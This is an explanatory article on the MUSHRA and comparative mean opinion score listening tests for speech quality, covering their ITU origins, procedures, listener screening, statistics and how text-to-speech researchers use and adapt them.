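# MUSHRA and comparative mean opinion score tests of speech quality: how they work, what they measure and where they fail

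## Why speech is judged by listeners, and the three main tests

MUSHRA and the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) are listening tests in which people rate recordings of speech, and the experimenter averages the ratings into a score for each system that made the recordings. In MUSHRA, which stands for Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor, the listener has several versions of one clip on a single page, beside the original recording, and rates each from 0 to 100. In a CMOS test, the listener hears two versions and rates one against the other, usually from -3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Both are alternatives to the older, simpler mean opinion score (MOS) test, in which the listener hears one clip at a time and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

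Researchers use the three tests to evaluate text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into spoken audio; codecs, which compress audio and then rebuild it; and software that cleans up noisy recordings. TTS developers also use them to support the bold claim that synthetic speech is now as good as a recording of a person.

### Why not let a computer do the marking?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, and listeners' scores are noisy. A codec's output should match its input, so a program can instead measure how much the two differ.

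A TTS system has no input recording to compare its output with. An experimenter can record someone reading the sentence and measure how far the synthetic clip is from that recording, but the same person might read it just as well with a pause in another place or the stress on another word. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, call speech synthesis "inherently one-to-many" for this reason. The problem is worst for prosody, the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech. The usual automatic measure lines up the pitch of the synthetic clip with the pitch of a recording, moment by moment, and adds up the differences. Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis*, point out that several renditions can suit a sentence and still differ from the recording, and that pitch measures often agree poorly with listeners.

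Minixhofer and colleagues measured this disagreement by having 200 people rate 20 TTS systems on four kinds of English speech, from clean audiobooks to children talking, and checking whether automatic measures ranked the systems in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PESQ and STOI, two long-established measures that compare speech with a recording, had correlations with the MOS between -0.34 and 0.07. Engineers designed them for telephony and speech enhancement. Mel-cepstral distortion, which compares the spectra of two clips, did somewhat better, with correlations of -0.31 to -0.46. These should be negative, since a larger distance should mean a lower rating.

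Another approach is to train a neural network to predict, without using the recording, the marks people would give. These predictors struggle with speech unlike their training material. In the same experiment, a recent one, UTMOSv2, correlated with the MOS at 0.39 on clean audiobook speech and 0.05 on children's speech. They also struggle to tell good systems apart. In *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026), the automatic scores of strong systems were all within about 2% of one another, so small errors in the measure could reorder them. Training a system against an automatic measure may also make its speech worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite work in which systems rewarded for speech that a transcription program could read began to speak in a monotone.

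Minixhofer and colleagues compared automatic measures of speech quality, and their own did best. It compares a collection of synthetic clips with a collection of real ones, so it needs no matching recordings. Its correlation with listeners' scores averaged 0.67 and never reached 0.8. Noise in those scores may explain some of the shortfall, but the researchers conclude that the measure cannot replace listeners.

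### The mean opinion score and its ceiling

A MOS comes from absolute category rating (ACR), in which a listener hears one clip, with no other to compare it with, and rates it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. ACR originated in telephone engineering. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, described it in an annex to its *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1993), and the 1996 version, known as P.800, is still in force. P.800 favours untrained listeners because the test was modelled on an ordinary caller with a receiver at one ear. According to Yang and colleagues, speech synthesis researchers around 2000 mostly inspected plots of the sound and listened informally, then moved to structured preference tests, and only later settled on the MOS.

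Although these ratings are called "absolute", *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers that MOS values cannot be meaningfully compared across papers. Each test has different listeners, clips and competing systems, and listeners tend to spread whatever they hear over the whole scale. In the tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, recordings of real people averaged 3.70 and the best synthetic system 3.41. If another laboratory reports 4.4 for its own system, that does not show that the system sounds better than those recordings. The labels may also differ between languages. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Subjective quality evaluation* notes that "excellent" and its Finnish or Arabic counterpart may not mark the same level.

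Even within a single test, good systems are hard to tell apart. Suppose two systems each get 200 ratings. System A gets 100 fives, 80 fours and 20 threes, which averages 4.4. System B gets 116 fives, 68 fours and 16 threes, which averages 4.5. The 0.1 difference may not mean that B is better.

Another 200 ratings would have given slightly different averages. A confidence interval expresses how much they might move. A 95% interval is a range calculated in such a way that, if the experimenter repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true average. The usual calculation is

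average ± 1.96 × S / √N

where S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings scatter, and N is the number of ratings. Here S is about 0.65 and N is 200, so the interval is ±0.09. A's true average plausibly lies between 4.31 and 4.49, and B's between 4.41 and 4.59. The ranges overlap, and the test has not clearly settled the order.

The interval shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. Yasuda and Toda, in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, use the rule that two averages must differ by twice the ± figure before one can rank them. By that rule, separating 4.4 from 4.5 needs ±0.05, or about 650 ratings per system with the scatter assumed here. Their own figure for ±0.05 is about 3,900, because it comes from simulated yes-or-no answers, which scatter as widely as answers can for a given average.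 In the real data they examined, which covered 175 synthetic voices with an average of 227 ratings each, the intervals of neighbouring systems overlapped heavily.

More ratings would not fix a second problem, saturation, in which ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Half of A's ratings are already fives, and a listener who gave A a five can't rate B any higher, even if they like it better. This shrinks the gap between the ratings of good systems.

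Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, ran ACR and MUSHRA on the same 100 clips in a codec experiment with online listeners. Where quality varied widely, as among three versions of the Opus codec, the two tests gave the same order. Among four strong codecs, ACR could not separate any codec from its neighbour in the ranking, even with eight ratings per clip. MUSHRA drew finer distinctions, though it too lost some power at the very top. The comparison favours MUSHRA, since Lechler and Balić took its results as the truth and scored ACR against them. Still, ACR was the less sensitive test here, because it showed no difference where MUSHRA showed a consistent one.

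### Listeners as their own yardstick

Some of the scatter in a listening test comes from the people. One listener is strict, another generous, and a difference of 0.1 between systems easily disappears among them. Suppose five listeners each hear many clips from A and B, and their personal averages are these:

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Listener 4 | Listener 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
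| System A | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| System B | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The listeners differ from one another by up to a full point, yet four of them prefer B and the fifth has no preference.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. Researchers call a difference "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold that is only a convention. If the experimenter treats the ten numbers as coming from ten unrelated people, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.7, so chance alone would often produce such a gap. If the experimenter instead subtracts each listener's mark for A from the same listener's mark for B and tests those differences, each listener's strictness cancels out and the p-value is about 0.03. A large p-value therefore does not show that two systems are equal,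 because the test or the analysis may not have been sensitive enough to tell them apart.

A test in which every listener rates every system has a repeated-measures design. This makes the test more sensitive, but the analysis must account for which listener gave each rating. Treating 200 ratings from 20 people as 200 independent opinions usually makes a system's confidence interval too narrow. ACR can also use repeated measures, but listeners hear each clip alone and must compare systems from memory. MUSHRA and CMOS present the clips together so that listeners can compare them directly.

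### Where MUSHRA and CMOS came from

MUSHRA began with broadcasters. Around 2000, radio was moving onto the internet, where low data rates forced codecs to degrade the sound audibly. The broadcasters' existing test was suited to damage so slight that even an expert has to listen closely for it, and it discriminated poorly among worse-sounding systems. A working group of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of broadcasters, tried the telephone tests on broadcast material. According to the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of coding systems* (2001), the first MUSHRA standard, none of them combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference and small confidence intervals from a reasonable number of listeners. So the group developed its own test, according to *Subjective quality of internet video codecs* (Kozamernik, Sunna and Wyckens,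 2005). In January 2000 the EBU reported to the ITU on listening tests of internet audio codecs (EBU, 2000), and the standard followed a year later. MUSHRA is meant only for systems that clearly damage a high-quality original. The standard recommends other methods for systems that might improve on the original.

CMOS comes from telephone testing. The 1993 ITU document already had a test in which listeners hear pairs of clips and rate how much worse the processed clip is than the original. That test doesn't suit a noise remover, whose output may sound better than its input. The ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), the P.800 revision, therefore added comparison category rating, in which listeners can rate the second clip as better or worse than the first. They use seven grades, from "much better" to "much worse", almost the same as those in an ITU (1990)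 recommendation for broadcasting. The CMOS is the average of these ratings.

Speech synthesis researchers borrowed both tests. Yang and colleagues trace CMOS in TTS papers from about 2019 and describe it as now a core part of human evaluation for new systems. CMOS was easy to adopt because it needs only two clips to compare, one of which is often a human recording. MUSHRA fitted less well because a TTS system has no original recording to reproduce. In *Dynamic Prosody Generation for Speech Synthesis using Linguistics-Driven Acoustic Embedding Selection* (2019), listeners scored four synthetic versions per page from 0 to 100, but they did not have to give any version 100 and did not always have a reference. Cooper and colleagues argue that no true MUSHRA test exists for TTS because researchers have not agreed on anchors, the deliberately degraded clips that stabilize the scale.

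### Four things a score may mean

When a test is used in a new field, its scale stays the same, but the scale's meaning may change. Readers commonly take a speech score to mean one of four things.

"Speech quality" can mean four things. For a codec engineer it means fidelity, or closeness to a particular recording. The 2001 MUSHRA standard has listeners judge "any and all detected differences" from the reference. In telephony it means overall quality, how good the clip sounds to someone who has no original to compare it with. TTS researchers usually mean naturalness, roughly how much the clip sounds like human speech. Naturalness has no agreed definition. Cooper and colleagues call it under-specified, and the Aalto chapter describes it as a word people often use when no other adjective fits. The fourth meaning is perceived realism, whether listeners take the clip for a recording of a real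 person.

Speech can easily do well on one of quality, realism and fidelity and badly on another. A friend's voice on a crackling phone line has poor quality but is perfectly realistic. If a codec rebuilds a clean, pleasant sentence with one wrong sound, the result has good quality but poor fidelity, and Lechler and Balić warn that listeners without a reference will miss the error. A synthetic announcer can sound clear and pleasant but obviously artificial. A TTS clip may sound human to everyone but be far from the original recording because it stresses a different word.

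Some rating scales combine several of the four into one number. In the listening test for *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), an AI model that can speak, raters judged fluency and clarity of pronunciation on a five-point scale. Grade 1 is for speech that is nearly unintelligible, grade 3 for awkward speech that is still easy to understand, and grade 5 for speech "nearly indistinguishable from a real human voice". Because the scale runs from how intelligible the speech is to how human it sounds, it is unclear how to grade a clip that is perfectly clear but obviously synthetic.

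## How a MUSHRA test runs

The ITU has revised its 2001 MUSHRA standard, Recommendation BS.1534, three times. The current version, BS.1534-3, is *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The ITU lists it as in force, and the drafts from the responsible working party's September 2025 meeting did not include a replacement.

As a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to compare three speech codecs, A, B and C. It has 20 recorded sentences and nine listeners.

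### Choosing the recordings

The experimenter first looks for recordings that are hard for the codecs, which the ITU calls "critical" material. If all three codecs reproduce a sentence almost perfectly, they will all score near 100 and the test can't separate them. No recording is hard for every system, so the experimenter has to look for hard recordings for each codec separately. One codec may do badly on a breathy voice and another on two people talking at once. A few expert listeners choose the recordings from a larger pool after hearing every system's version of each one.

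The test material can be demanding, but it should be typical of what the systems will carry in use. The ITU rules out artificial signals designed to break a particular system. The content should also be neither so interesting nor so tiresome that it distracts the listener from the sound.

A MUSHRA score describes how a system performs on recordings that the experimenter chose for their difficulty. A codec that scores 60 on them may sound excellent on most phone calls, and it would score higher at a laboratory that used easier sentences.

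The ITU suggests about 1.5 times as many recordings as systems, and at least five. Three codecs would need only five, so 20 is well above the minimum. Each recording should last about 10 seconds and preferably no more than 12. In a longer clip, listeners tend to judge by the beginning, the end or a short stretch they happened to replay. Shorter clips also make the test less tiring.

### Finding and training listeners

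The ITU recommends experienced listeners because they give reliable results sooner, even though the damage in a MUSHRA test should be easy to hear. It defines experience by how well a listener performs in the test. The experimenter repeats some of the clips and checks whether the listener gives the same clip similar scores each time and gives different clips different scores.

Listeners must be trained before scoring starts. They hear the full range of quality in the test and practise with the software, and the experimenter discards any scores from this stage. Listeners may describe the faults they hear to one another, but they may not discuss how they would score them. Either everyone uses headphones or everyone uses loudspeakers.

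The ITU says that 20 listeners are often enough if the test is tightly controlled. It adds that the result holds, in principle, only for the group of experienced listeners who took part, and that a larger panel makes it more reasonable to generalize.

The ITU also lets experimenters analyse the scores as they come in and stop recruiting once the result is significant enough. Without a statistical correction, this is risky because each analysis adds to the probability of finding a difference by chance. An experimenter who analyses the scores of two equally good systems five times, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of declaring one of them better.

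### The page of clips

Each recorded sentence gets its own page. At the top is a button for the open reference, the original recording, which the listener knows to be the original. The other buttons play the clips to be scored, in an order the listener can't predict. In the example there are six:

| Clip | One listener's score |
|---|---|
| Hidden reference (the original again, unlabelled) | 100 |
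| Codec A | 74 |
| Codec C | 71 |
| Codec B | 66 |
| Mid anchor (the original without frequencies above 7 kHz) | 52 |
| Low anchor (the original without frequencies above 3.5 kHz) | 20 |

The low anchor sounds muffled, like an old telephone, and the mid anchor less so. Both are compulsory, although neither sounds much like the distortion from a modern speech codec. Experimenters may add other anchors, but the ITU warns against using these to convert scores from one test to another.

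A page should hold at most 12 clips to score, which leaves room for nine systems besides the hidden reference and the two anchors. The open reference does not count towards the 12.

The listener can play the clips in any order, as often as they like, and can loop any stretch of at least half a second. The software fades each clip out and the next one in over 5 milliseconds, so that an abrupt change at the join doesn't help the listener recognize a clip. The listener should be able to move only the slider for the clip now playing. Otherwise, some people play two clips before scoring the first, and on a crowded page they can easily move the wrong slider.

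### Why switching helps

The broadcasters' older test, designed for very slight damage, presents one system at a time. The listener hears a labelled reference and two unlabelled clips, one from the system and the other a repeat of the reference. When the damage is obvious, the hard part is deciding which of two systems' faults is worse, and listeners in the older test never hear those faults side by side.

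Suppose codec A sounds a little dull and codec B a little metallic, both are far from the original, and the gap between them is small. If a listener scores A against the original and then B against the original ten minutes later, their use of the scale will have drifted in between. If that drift has a standard deviation of 8 points on each page, the difference between two scores from separate pages has a standard deviation of about 11 points (8 × √2), which would easily hide a true gap of 4 points.

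In a MUSHRA test, the listener can switch from clip A to clip B in the middle of a word and set one clip's slider higher than the other's. If the listener's scoring drifts from page to page, both scores move together, so the drift mostly cancels out of the difference. Listeners could also compare the clips directly in separate pairs, but six clips make 15 pairs, and one MUSHRA page covers them all.

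According to the ITU, listeners usually first estimate quality roughly, then rank the clips, and then settle on scores. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, describes a similar process from informal observation, in which listeners first set the sliders roughly to rank the clips and then fine-tune them.

A clip's score depends partly on which other clips are on the page, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Zieliński suspected that the row of sliders might lead people to space their scores evenly, and tested a version with a single slider for rating one clip at a time. The change made no significant difference, so the layout is probably not the cause.

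### What the score measures

The scale has five equal bands: bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. A score of 74 falls in the "good" band, but listeners might not call the codec good if they heard it alone. Zieliński (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, concludes that scores from such tests are relative and warns researchers not to read a level of quality off the labels. The labels may also distort the scale, but Balyka and Zieliński (2025), who compared labelled and unlabelled scales with over 120 novice listeners in *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, report that the spacing habit distorts it more.

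The ITU's model instructions tell listeners to give at least one clip on each page a score of 100, because one of the clips is the original. Listeners do not have to put the worst clip in the "bad" band.

The ITU's preferred attribute is "basic audio quality", meaning fidelity to the reference, so any difference the listener detects counts. A codec that made a dull recording brighter and more pleasant would still have introduced a difference, and the scale stops at 100, so listeners could not rate the result above the reference. Experimenters may ask about other attributes, but only one per page, and should ask about basic audio quality first.

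However, the model instructions don't include this definition. They ask listeners to judge the "quality level" of each clip, without telling them to mark down every difference from the reference. For a codec the distinction rarely matters, because nearly every audible difference is damage. With a synthetic voice, one listener could reasonably follow these instructions and give a high score to a clip that sounds excellent but nothing like the reference, while another could just as reasonably give it a low score because it sounds so different.

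### Screening the listeners

The hidden reference and the mid anchor let the experimenter check the listeners as well as the codecs. The ITU has a rule for each:

- Exclude a listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings.
- Exclude a listener who scores the mid anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the recordings.

In the example, 15% of 20 recordings is three. Listener 8 scored the hidden reference below 90 on three pages, which is exactly the 15% allowed, so listener 8 stays. Listener 9 did so on four pages, or 20%, so the experimenter drops all of listener 9's scores, including those for the codecs. How far below 90 the scores fall makes no difference, so listener 9 would be dropped even if all four were 88, and listener 8 would stay even if all three were 40.

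The rule is also much harsher in a short test. If a careful listener has a 10% chance of underrating the hidden reference on any one page, the chance of exclusion over 20 recordings, which takes four or more underratings, is about 13%. With the minimum of five recordings, one underrating is 20% of the total and enough for exclusion, so the chance rises to 41%.

The second rule has an exception. If more than a quarter of the listeners score the mid anchor above 90 on a recording, the filter probably did little damage to that recording, and the experimenter should not exclude anyone because of it. This could well happen with speech, since some voices have little energy above 7 kHz.

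Many novices can fail the screening. In Zieliński's experiment, which used a similar screening, 120 first-time listeners rated versions of a jazz-rock recording with the high frequencies filtered out to varying degrees. Fourteen failed to pick out the hidden reference, and another seven could not tell it from the next best clip or gave inconsistent scores.

After screening the listeners, the experimenter looks for odd individual scores. Suppose seven people score the same clip 62, 64, 65, 67, 68, 71 and 7. The ITU's rule flags any score that lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Here the middle half runs from 63 to 67.5, so the lower limit is 63 - 1.5 × 4.5, or about 56, and the 7 is well below it. The experimenter may delete the 7 only after finding that it was a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse, and not the listener's real opinion.

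### Comparing two systems

Eight listeners remain. The table gives each one's average score for codecs A and B over the 20 recordings.

| Listener | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec A | 72 | 65 | 81 | 58 | 77 | 69 | 62 | 76 | 70 | 70.5 |
| Codec B | 66 | 63 | 74 | 59 | 72 | 61 | 60 | 73 | 66 | 64.5 |
| A minus B | 6 | 2 | 7 | -1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

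The paired t-test uses the differences in the bottom row. Their mean is 4 points and their standard deviation is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by √8 gives a standard error of about 1.07, the likely size of the error in the mean. The mean is 3.7 times its standard error, which for eight listeners gives a p-value of about 0.007. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

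The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Where they don't, the ITU suggests the sign test, which counts only how many listeners favoured each codec. Seven of the eight favoured A, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The sign test treats listener 6's 8-point preference and listener 2's 2-point preference as equal, so it needs more listeners than the t-test to detect the same difference.

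The ITU also describes a permutation test, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The experimenter pools all 16 scores, splits them at random into two groups of eight, records the difference between the group medians, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a larger difference than the real one. In the example it is about 0.23, because the random splits ignore which listener gave which score, whereas the t-test described in the ITU's notes keeps each listener's scores together.

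The experimenter can fix this by swapping A and B at random within each listener's pair of scores. With eight listeners there are 256 possible arrangements, and only four produce a mean gap of at least 4 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.016. A reader who finds "permutation test" in a MUSHRA paper should check whether the scores were swapped within each listener's pair.

Comparing three codecs in pairs takes three tests, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The ITU gives an example with five systems, which make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and each test used the 0.05 threshold, there would be a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the tests are independent.

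It therefore recommends starting with an overall test, a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the systems differ by more than the leftover scatter would explain. Including the anchors makes this test almost useless, because listeners will nearly always score a muffled clip below the others, and the result will be significant even if the three codecs are identical.

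For the follow-up comparisons, the ITU recommends a correction called Hochberg's procedure. Suppose the three p-values are 0.20 for A against C, 0.03 for B against C and 0.007 for A against B. The experimenter compares the largest with 0.05, the next with half of 0.05 (0.025) and the smallest with a third of 0.05 (0.017). Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, that comparison and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Here 0.20 and 0.03 fail and 0.007 passes, so the test has shown only that A beats B. The ITU would accept a finding of no difference between A and C only if the experimenter could show that the test was sensitive enough to detect one.

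Averaging over recordings can also hide differences between them. A's 4-point lead might be 4 points on every sentence, or 20 points on four sentences and nothing on the other 16. In the second case, B has a specific weakness that a developer could fix. The ANOVA can test whether the lead varies between sentences, and the ITU advises experimenters to check this before merging the recordings.

### Medians or means

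The ITU makes the median the main figure. The median is the middle score, so one extreme score barely changes it. Suppose the listener who entered 7 in the panel of seven had meant to enter 70. The error lowers the mean from about 67 to 58, but the median only from 67 to 65. The ITU values this robustness because panels are small and the scale stops at 100. It still allows means, which ANOVA needs.

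Medians and means can give different impressions of the same data. The medians of A and B are 6 points apart, while the means are 4 points apart. The median of the listeners' preferences for A, in the bottom row, is also 4 points, so subtracting one published median from the other would overstate A's lead.

The ITU requires the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, alongside the median and describes it as a measure of confidence in the median. That description is misleading because the interquartile range measures how much listeners disagree. It stays about the same as the panel grows, while uncertainty about the median shrinks. Two systems can have wide, overlapping ranges even though almost every listener prefers the same one.

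Neither figure works if the listeners fall into two camps. Suppose half of them can't bear a codec's metallic ring and score it 40, and the other half barely notice it and score it 80. The mean and the median are both 60, which nobody chose. The ITU asks experimenters to plot the scores first and offers a coefficient to help spot such splits:

b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n - 1)² / ((n - 2)(n - 3)))

where n is the number of scores, g is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k their excess kurtosis (how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve). For a large panel, a bell curve gives about 0.33, scores spread evenly along the scale give 0.56, and two tight, equal camps give nearly 1. The ITU treats anything above 5/9, or 0.56, as a sign of more than one camp, and advises analysing the camps separately.

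The final report must give the median and interquartile range for each condition, and should include plots, means with 95% confidence intervals and the significant differences. It should describe the recordings, equipment, anchors and screening method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

### When a result may be invalid

Scores in a MUSHRA test should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most systems score between 80 and 100, the results may be invalid. The ITU gives three likely reasons: the listeners were inexperienced, the recordings were too easy, or MUSHRA was the wrong test for such good systems.

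This matters for current speech systems. If a paper reports 92 for a new codec, 90 for its rival and 95 for the hidden reference, all three scores fall in the range the warning covers. They may still rank the two codecs correctly, but the listeners had little of the scale left to express a preference.

The ITU also complains that the name is "often misused for tests not using reference and anchors". This is true of much of the work on synthetic speech. A test without a reference and anchors still allows direct comparison, but it loses the fixed top of the scale, the steadying effect of the anchors and both screening rules, which need a hidden reference and a mid anchor.

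### Why the ITU revised the test in 2014

Many of these rules are fairly recent. By 2010, Nagel, Sporer and Sedlmeier had warned that researchers often analysed MUSHRA scores without understanding the statistics. In June 2011 the ITU working party asked other standards groups for examples of "problems, pitfalls, misuse, and misconceptions" in its listening tests, and by October it was circulating a working document for a revision. The ITU approved the new version in June 2014.

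Liebetrau, Nagel and colleagues (2014), in *Revision of Rec. ITU-R BS.1534*, explain that studies had found weaknesses that let biases and errors into the scores. The revision was meant to reduce them. The main changes from the ITU's 2003 version were these:

| | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a clip | Up to 20 seconds | About 10 seconds, preferably no more than 12 |
| Compulsory anchors | 3.5 kHz | 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz |
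| Most systems on a page | 12 | 9 |
| Screening | Left largely to the experimenter | The 90-point and 15% rules |
| Headline result | Mean and 95% confidence interval | Median and interquartile range |

The most important change is probably in how listeners are screened. The 2003 version suggested that experimenters might reject listeners whose scores were at one end of the scale when most people's were elsewhere. This removes people for disagreeing with the majority and makes the panel look more unanimous than it was. Under the new rules, experimenters judge listeners mainly by their scores for two clips whose quality is already known.

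The ITU's 2014 text also introduced the warning about scores above 80 and the complaint about the name. It dropped the older advice to use another method for systems that might improve on the original, such as noise removers or synthetic voices. The 2015 version kept these changes and mainly added rules for newer surround-sound formats and loudspeaker layouts.

In 2015 Zieliński judged that the revision had made the instructions clearer and fuller, but that nobody had shown that it fundamentally reduced bias in the scores. In the slider experiment, which included both compulsory anchors, the way listeners spread their scores along the scale still depended on the other clips. The experiment was not a strict test of the new rules, because the listeners were novices and the clips lasted 20 seconds.

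## How a comparative mean opinion score test runs

A CMOS test gives listeners a pair of clips to compare, with no sliders or anchors and usually no labelled original. The test is quick to set up and easy to explain, but the result depends heavily on which clips the experimenter pairs and in what order.

### Rating a pair of clips

The test follows the ITU's comparison category rating. The experimenter pairs the system under test with a baseline, which can be the original recording or another system, and plays the two clips in random order without saying which is which. The listener then rates the second clip against the first. In a guide by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, the grades between the two extremes are 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "about the same", with matching negative grades. The grade therefore records which clip the listener prefers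 and how strongly.

Neither clip has to be a clean original. NTIA considers the method suitable for comparing two impaired clips.

The experimenter wants to know how the system compares with the baseline, but the listener has compared the second clip with the first. When the system came first, the experimenter has to reverse the sign of the rating. Four trials might look like this:

| Trial | First clip | Second clip | Listener's rating | Score for the system |
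|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | System | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | System | Baseline | +1 | -1 |
| 3 | Baseline | System | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | System | Baseline | 0 | 0 |

The CMOS is the average of the last column, -0.25, so listeners slightly preferred the baseline. An experimenter who forgot to reverse the signs would report +0.25 and wrongly conclude that listeners preferred the other system.

Some speech synthesis researchers define the scale the other way round, so that +3 means the first or left-hand clip is much better. This doesn't affect the results if they convert the ratings correctly. A reader can check the conversion by finding the baseline, which has a score of exactly 0, and confirming that an obviously weak system has a negative score.

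### Balancing the order

Listeners may favour the first or second clip they hear, regardless of its quality. Suppose a system is truly 0.1 worse than the baseline, and listeners add 0.3 to whichever clip comes second. If the system always comes second, it scores -0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2 and appears better than the baseline. If it always comes first, the baseline gets the extra 0.3 and the system scores -0.4. Averaging equal numbers of both orders gives the true difference, -0.1.

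Random order does not guarantee that each system plays first equally often. If an experimenter tosses a coin once for each of 40 sentences and uses the resulting orders for every listener, a split of 23 to 17 would be quite ordinary. With the bias above, that split would shift the score by about 0.045, which is small, but TTS papers now report differences of this size. It is safer to play each pair in one order to half the listeners and in the opposite order to the rest. Comparing the two halves then also shows how large the bias was.

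The clips should also be equally loud, because listeners often mistake a louder clip for a better one.

### How speech synthesis researchers run it

TTS researchers have mostly kept the seven grades and changed much of the rest of the procedure. *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested MELLE, which imitates a voice from a short sample. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tested a voice-imitating system of the same name in English and Mandarin. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used CMOS in a study of training such a system to forget particular people's voices.

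| | Scale | Baseline | Listeners | Material | What listeners judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | -3 to +3, whole points | Recording of the same sentence | Native English speakers, at least 10 per clip | 40 clips, one per speaker | Naturalness |
| Chen and colleagues | -3 to +3, whole points | A reference clip, with the recordings' own score then subtracted | 20 native speakers per language | 30 rounds of randomly chosen clips | Overall quality |
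| Kim and colleagues | -3 to +3, whole points | The other system in the pair | 25 people with no audio expertise | A session of under 10 minutes | Sound quality, mumbling and unclear phrases |

Other researchers use half-point steps or a shorter scale from -2 to +2. Some use their new system as the baseline, so it scores 0 and any human recordings in the test usually score above 0.

The last column of the table matters as much as the scale. Kim and colleagues' printed instructions direct listeners' attention to mumbling and sound quality, so a synthetic clip with perfect diction and a flat, mechanical rhythm could tie with a human recording. The same clip would probably lose if listeners were judging naturalness, but a paper would report both results as "CMOS".

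Chen and colleagues departed further from the telephone procedure. They told listeners to rate clips "only compared to the reference on top" and to play all the material before rating any of it. Each system's published score is its average rating minus the average rating of the human recordings. If the human recordings averaged -0.2 against the reference and a system averaged +0.1, its CMOS would be +0.3.

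Their description doesn't identify the reference. If it was the recording, an unlabelled copy of the recording should score 0, and the subtraction corrects for listeners who heard a difference that wasn't there. If it was something else, such as the voice sample that the system imitated, listeners may never have compared the system's speech with the recording directly. Either way, the procedure is more like a MUSHRA page with seven grades than a blind pair.

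Panels are often small. Chen and colleagues report that 12 native speakers judged 20 samples in a test of NaturalSpeech 3, another TTS system. Chen's group asks researchers to recruit more listeners and to release the clips they used, so that others can check the results.

### What an average of zero can hide

Ten listeners compare a system with a recording, and their ratings are +2, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, -1, -1 and -2. The average is 0. It would also be 0 if all ten had found the clips about the same, or if five had found the system clearly better and five clearly worse:

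| Ratings | Average | Prefer the system | No preference | Prefer the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings of 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The ten mixed ratings | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Five of +2 and five of -2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two clips sound equally good to everyone only in the first row. In the last row, every listener has a definite preference, and the preferences cancel out.

Published averages close to zero have the same ambiguity. MELLE scored -0.032 against human recordings. If each of its 40 clips had exactly 10 ratings, the 400 ratings added up to about -13. That total could come from 13 ratings of "slightly worse" and 387 ties, or from 150 ratings of "slightly better", 163 of "slightly worse" and 87 ties. In the second case, listeners preferred one clip to the other in more than three-quarters of the ratings. TTS developers cite averages like this as evidence that a system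 has matched human speech, so it matters which mix of ratings produced the average.

A researcher can prevent the confusion by publishing the number of ratings at each grade. Averages for each sentence and each listener show where the disagreement comes from. If a system beats the recording on statements and loses on questions, its developers have a specific fault to fix. If half the listeners prefer it on every sentence and the other half never do, the cause is more likely a difference of taste.

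An average also treats the grades as equally spaced, so one "much better" counts as much as three ratings of "slightly better", but listeners may not use the words that way. If six listeners give +1, three give -2 and one gives -1, the average is -0.1. The system is rated worse overall, although six of the ten listeners preferred it, because each -2 counts twice as much as a +1.

### Every score is relative to a baseline

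A CMOS of -0.1 means that listeners rated the system slightly below one baseline on one set of sentences. If the baseline changes, so does the score. Meng and colleagues used the original recordings, sampled 16,000 times a second, and point out that the paper on VALL-E 2, another Microsoft system, used recordings converted to 24,000 samples a second. Both teams compared their speech with "the ground truth", the usual name for the human recording, but the audio was different, so one cannot rank the two systems by comparing the scores in the two papers.

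The same system can also get very different scores within a single paper. In the test by Chen and colleagues, FireRedTTS scored -1.46 in English and -0.49 in Mandarin. It may well speak Mandarin better than English, but the sentences, listeners and human recordings also changed, so we can't tell from the scores how much each factor contributed.

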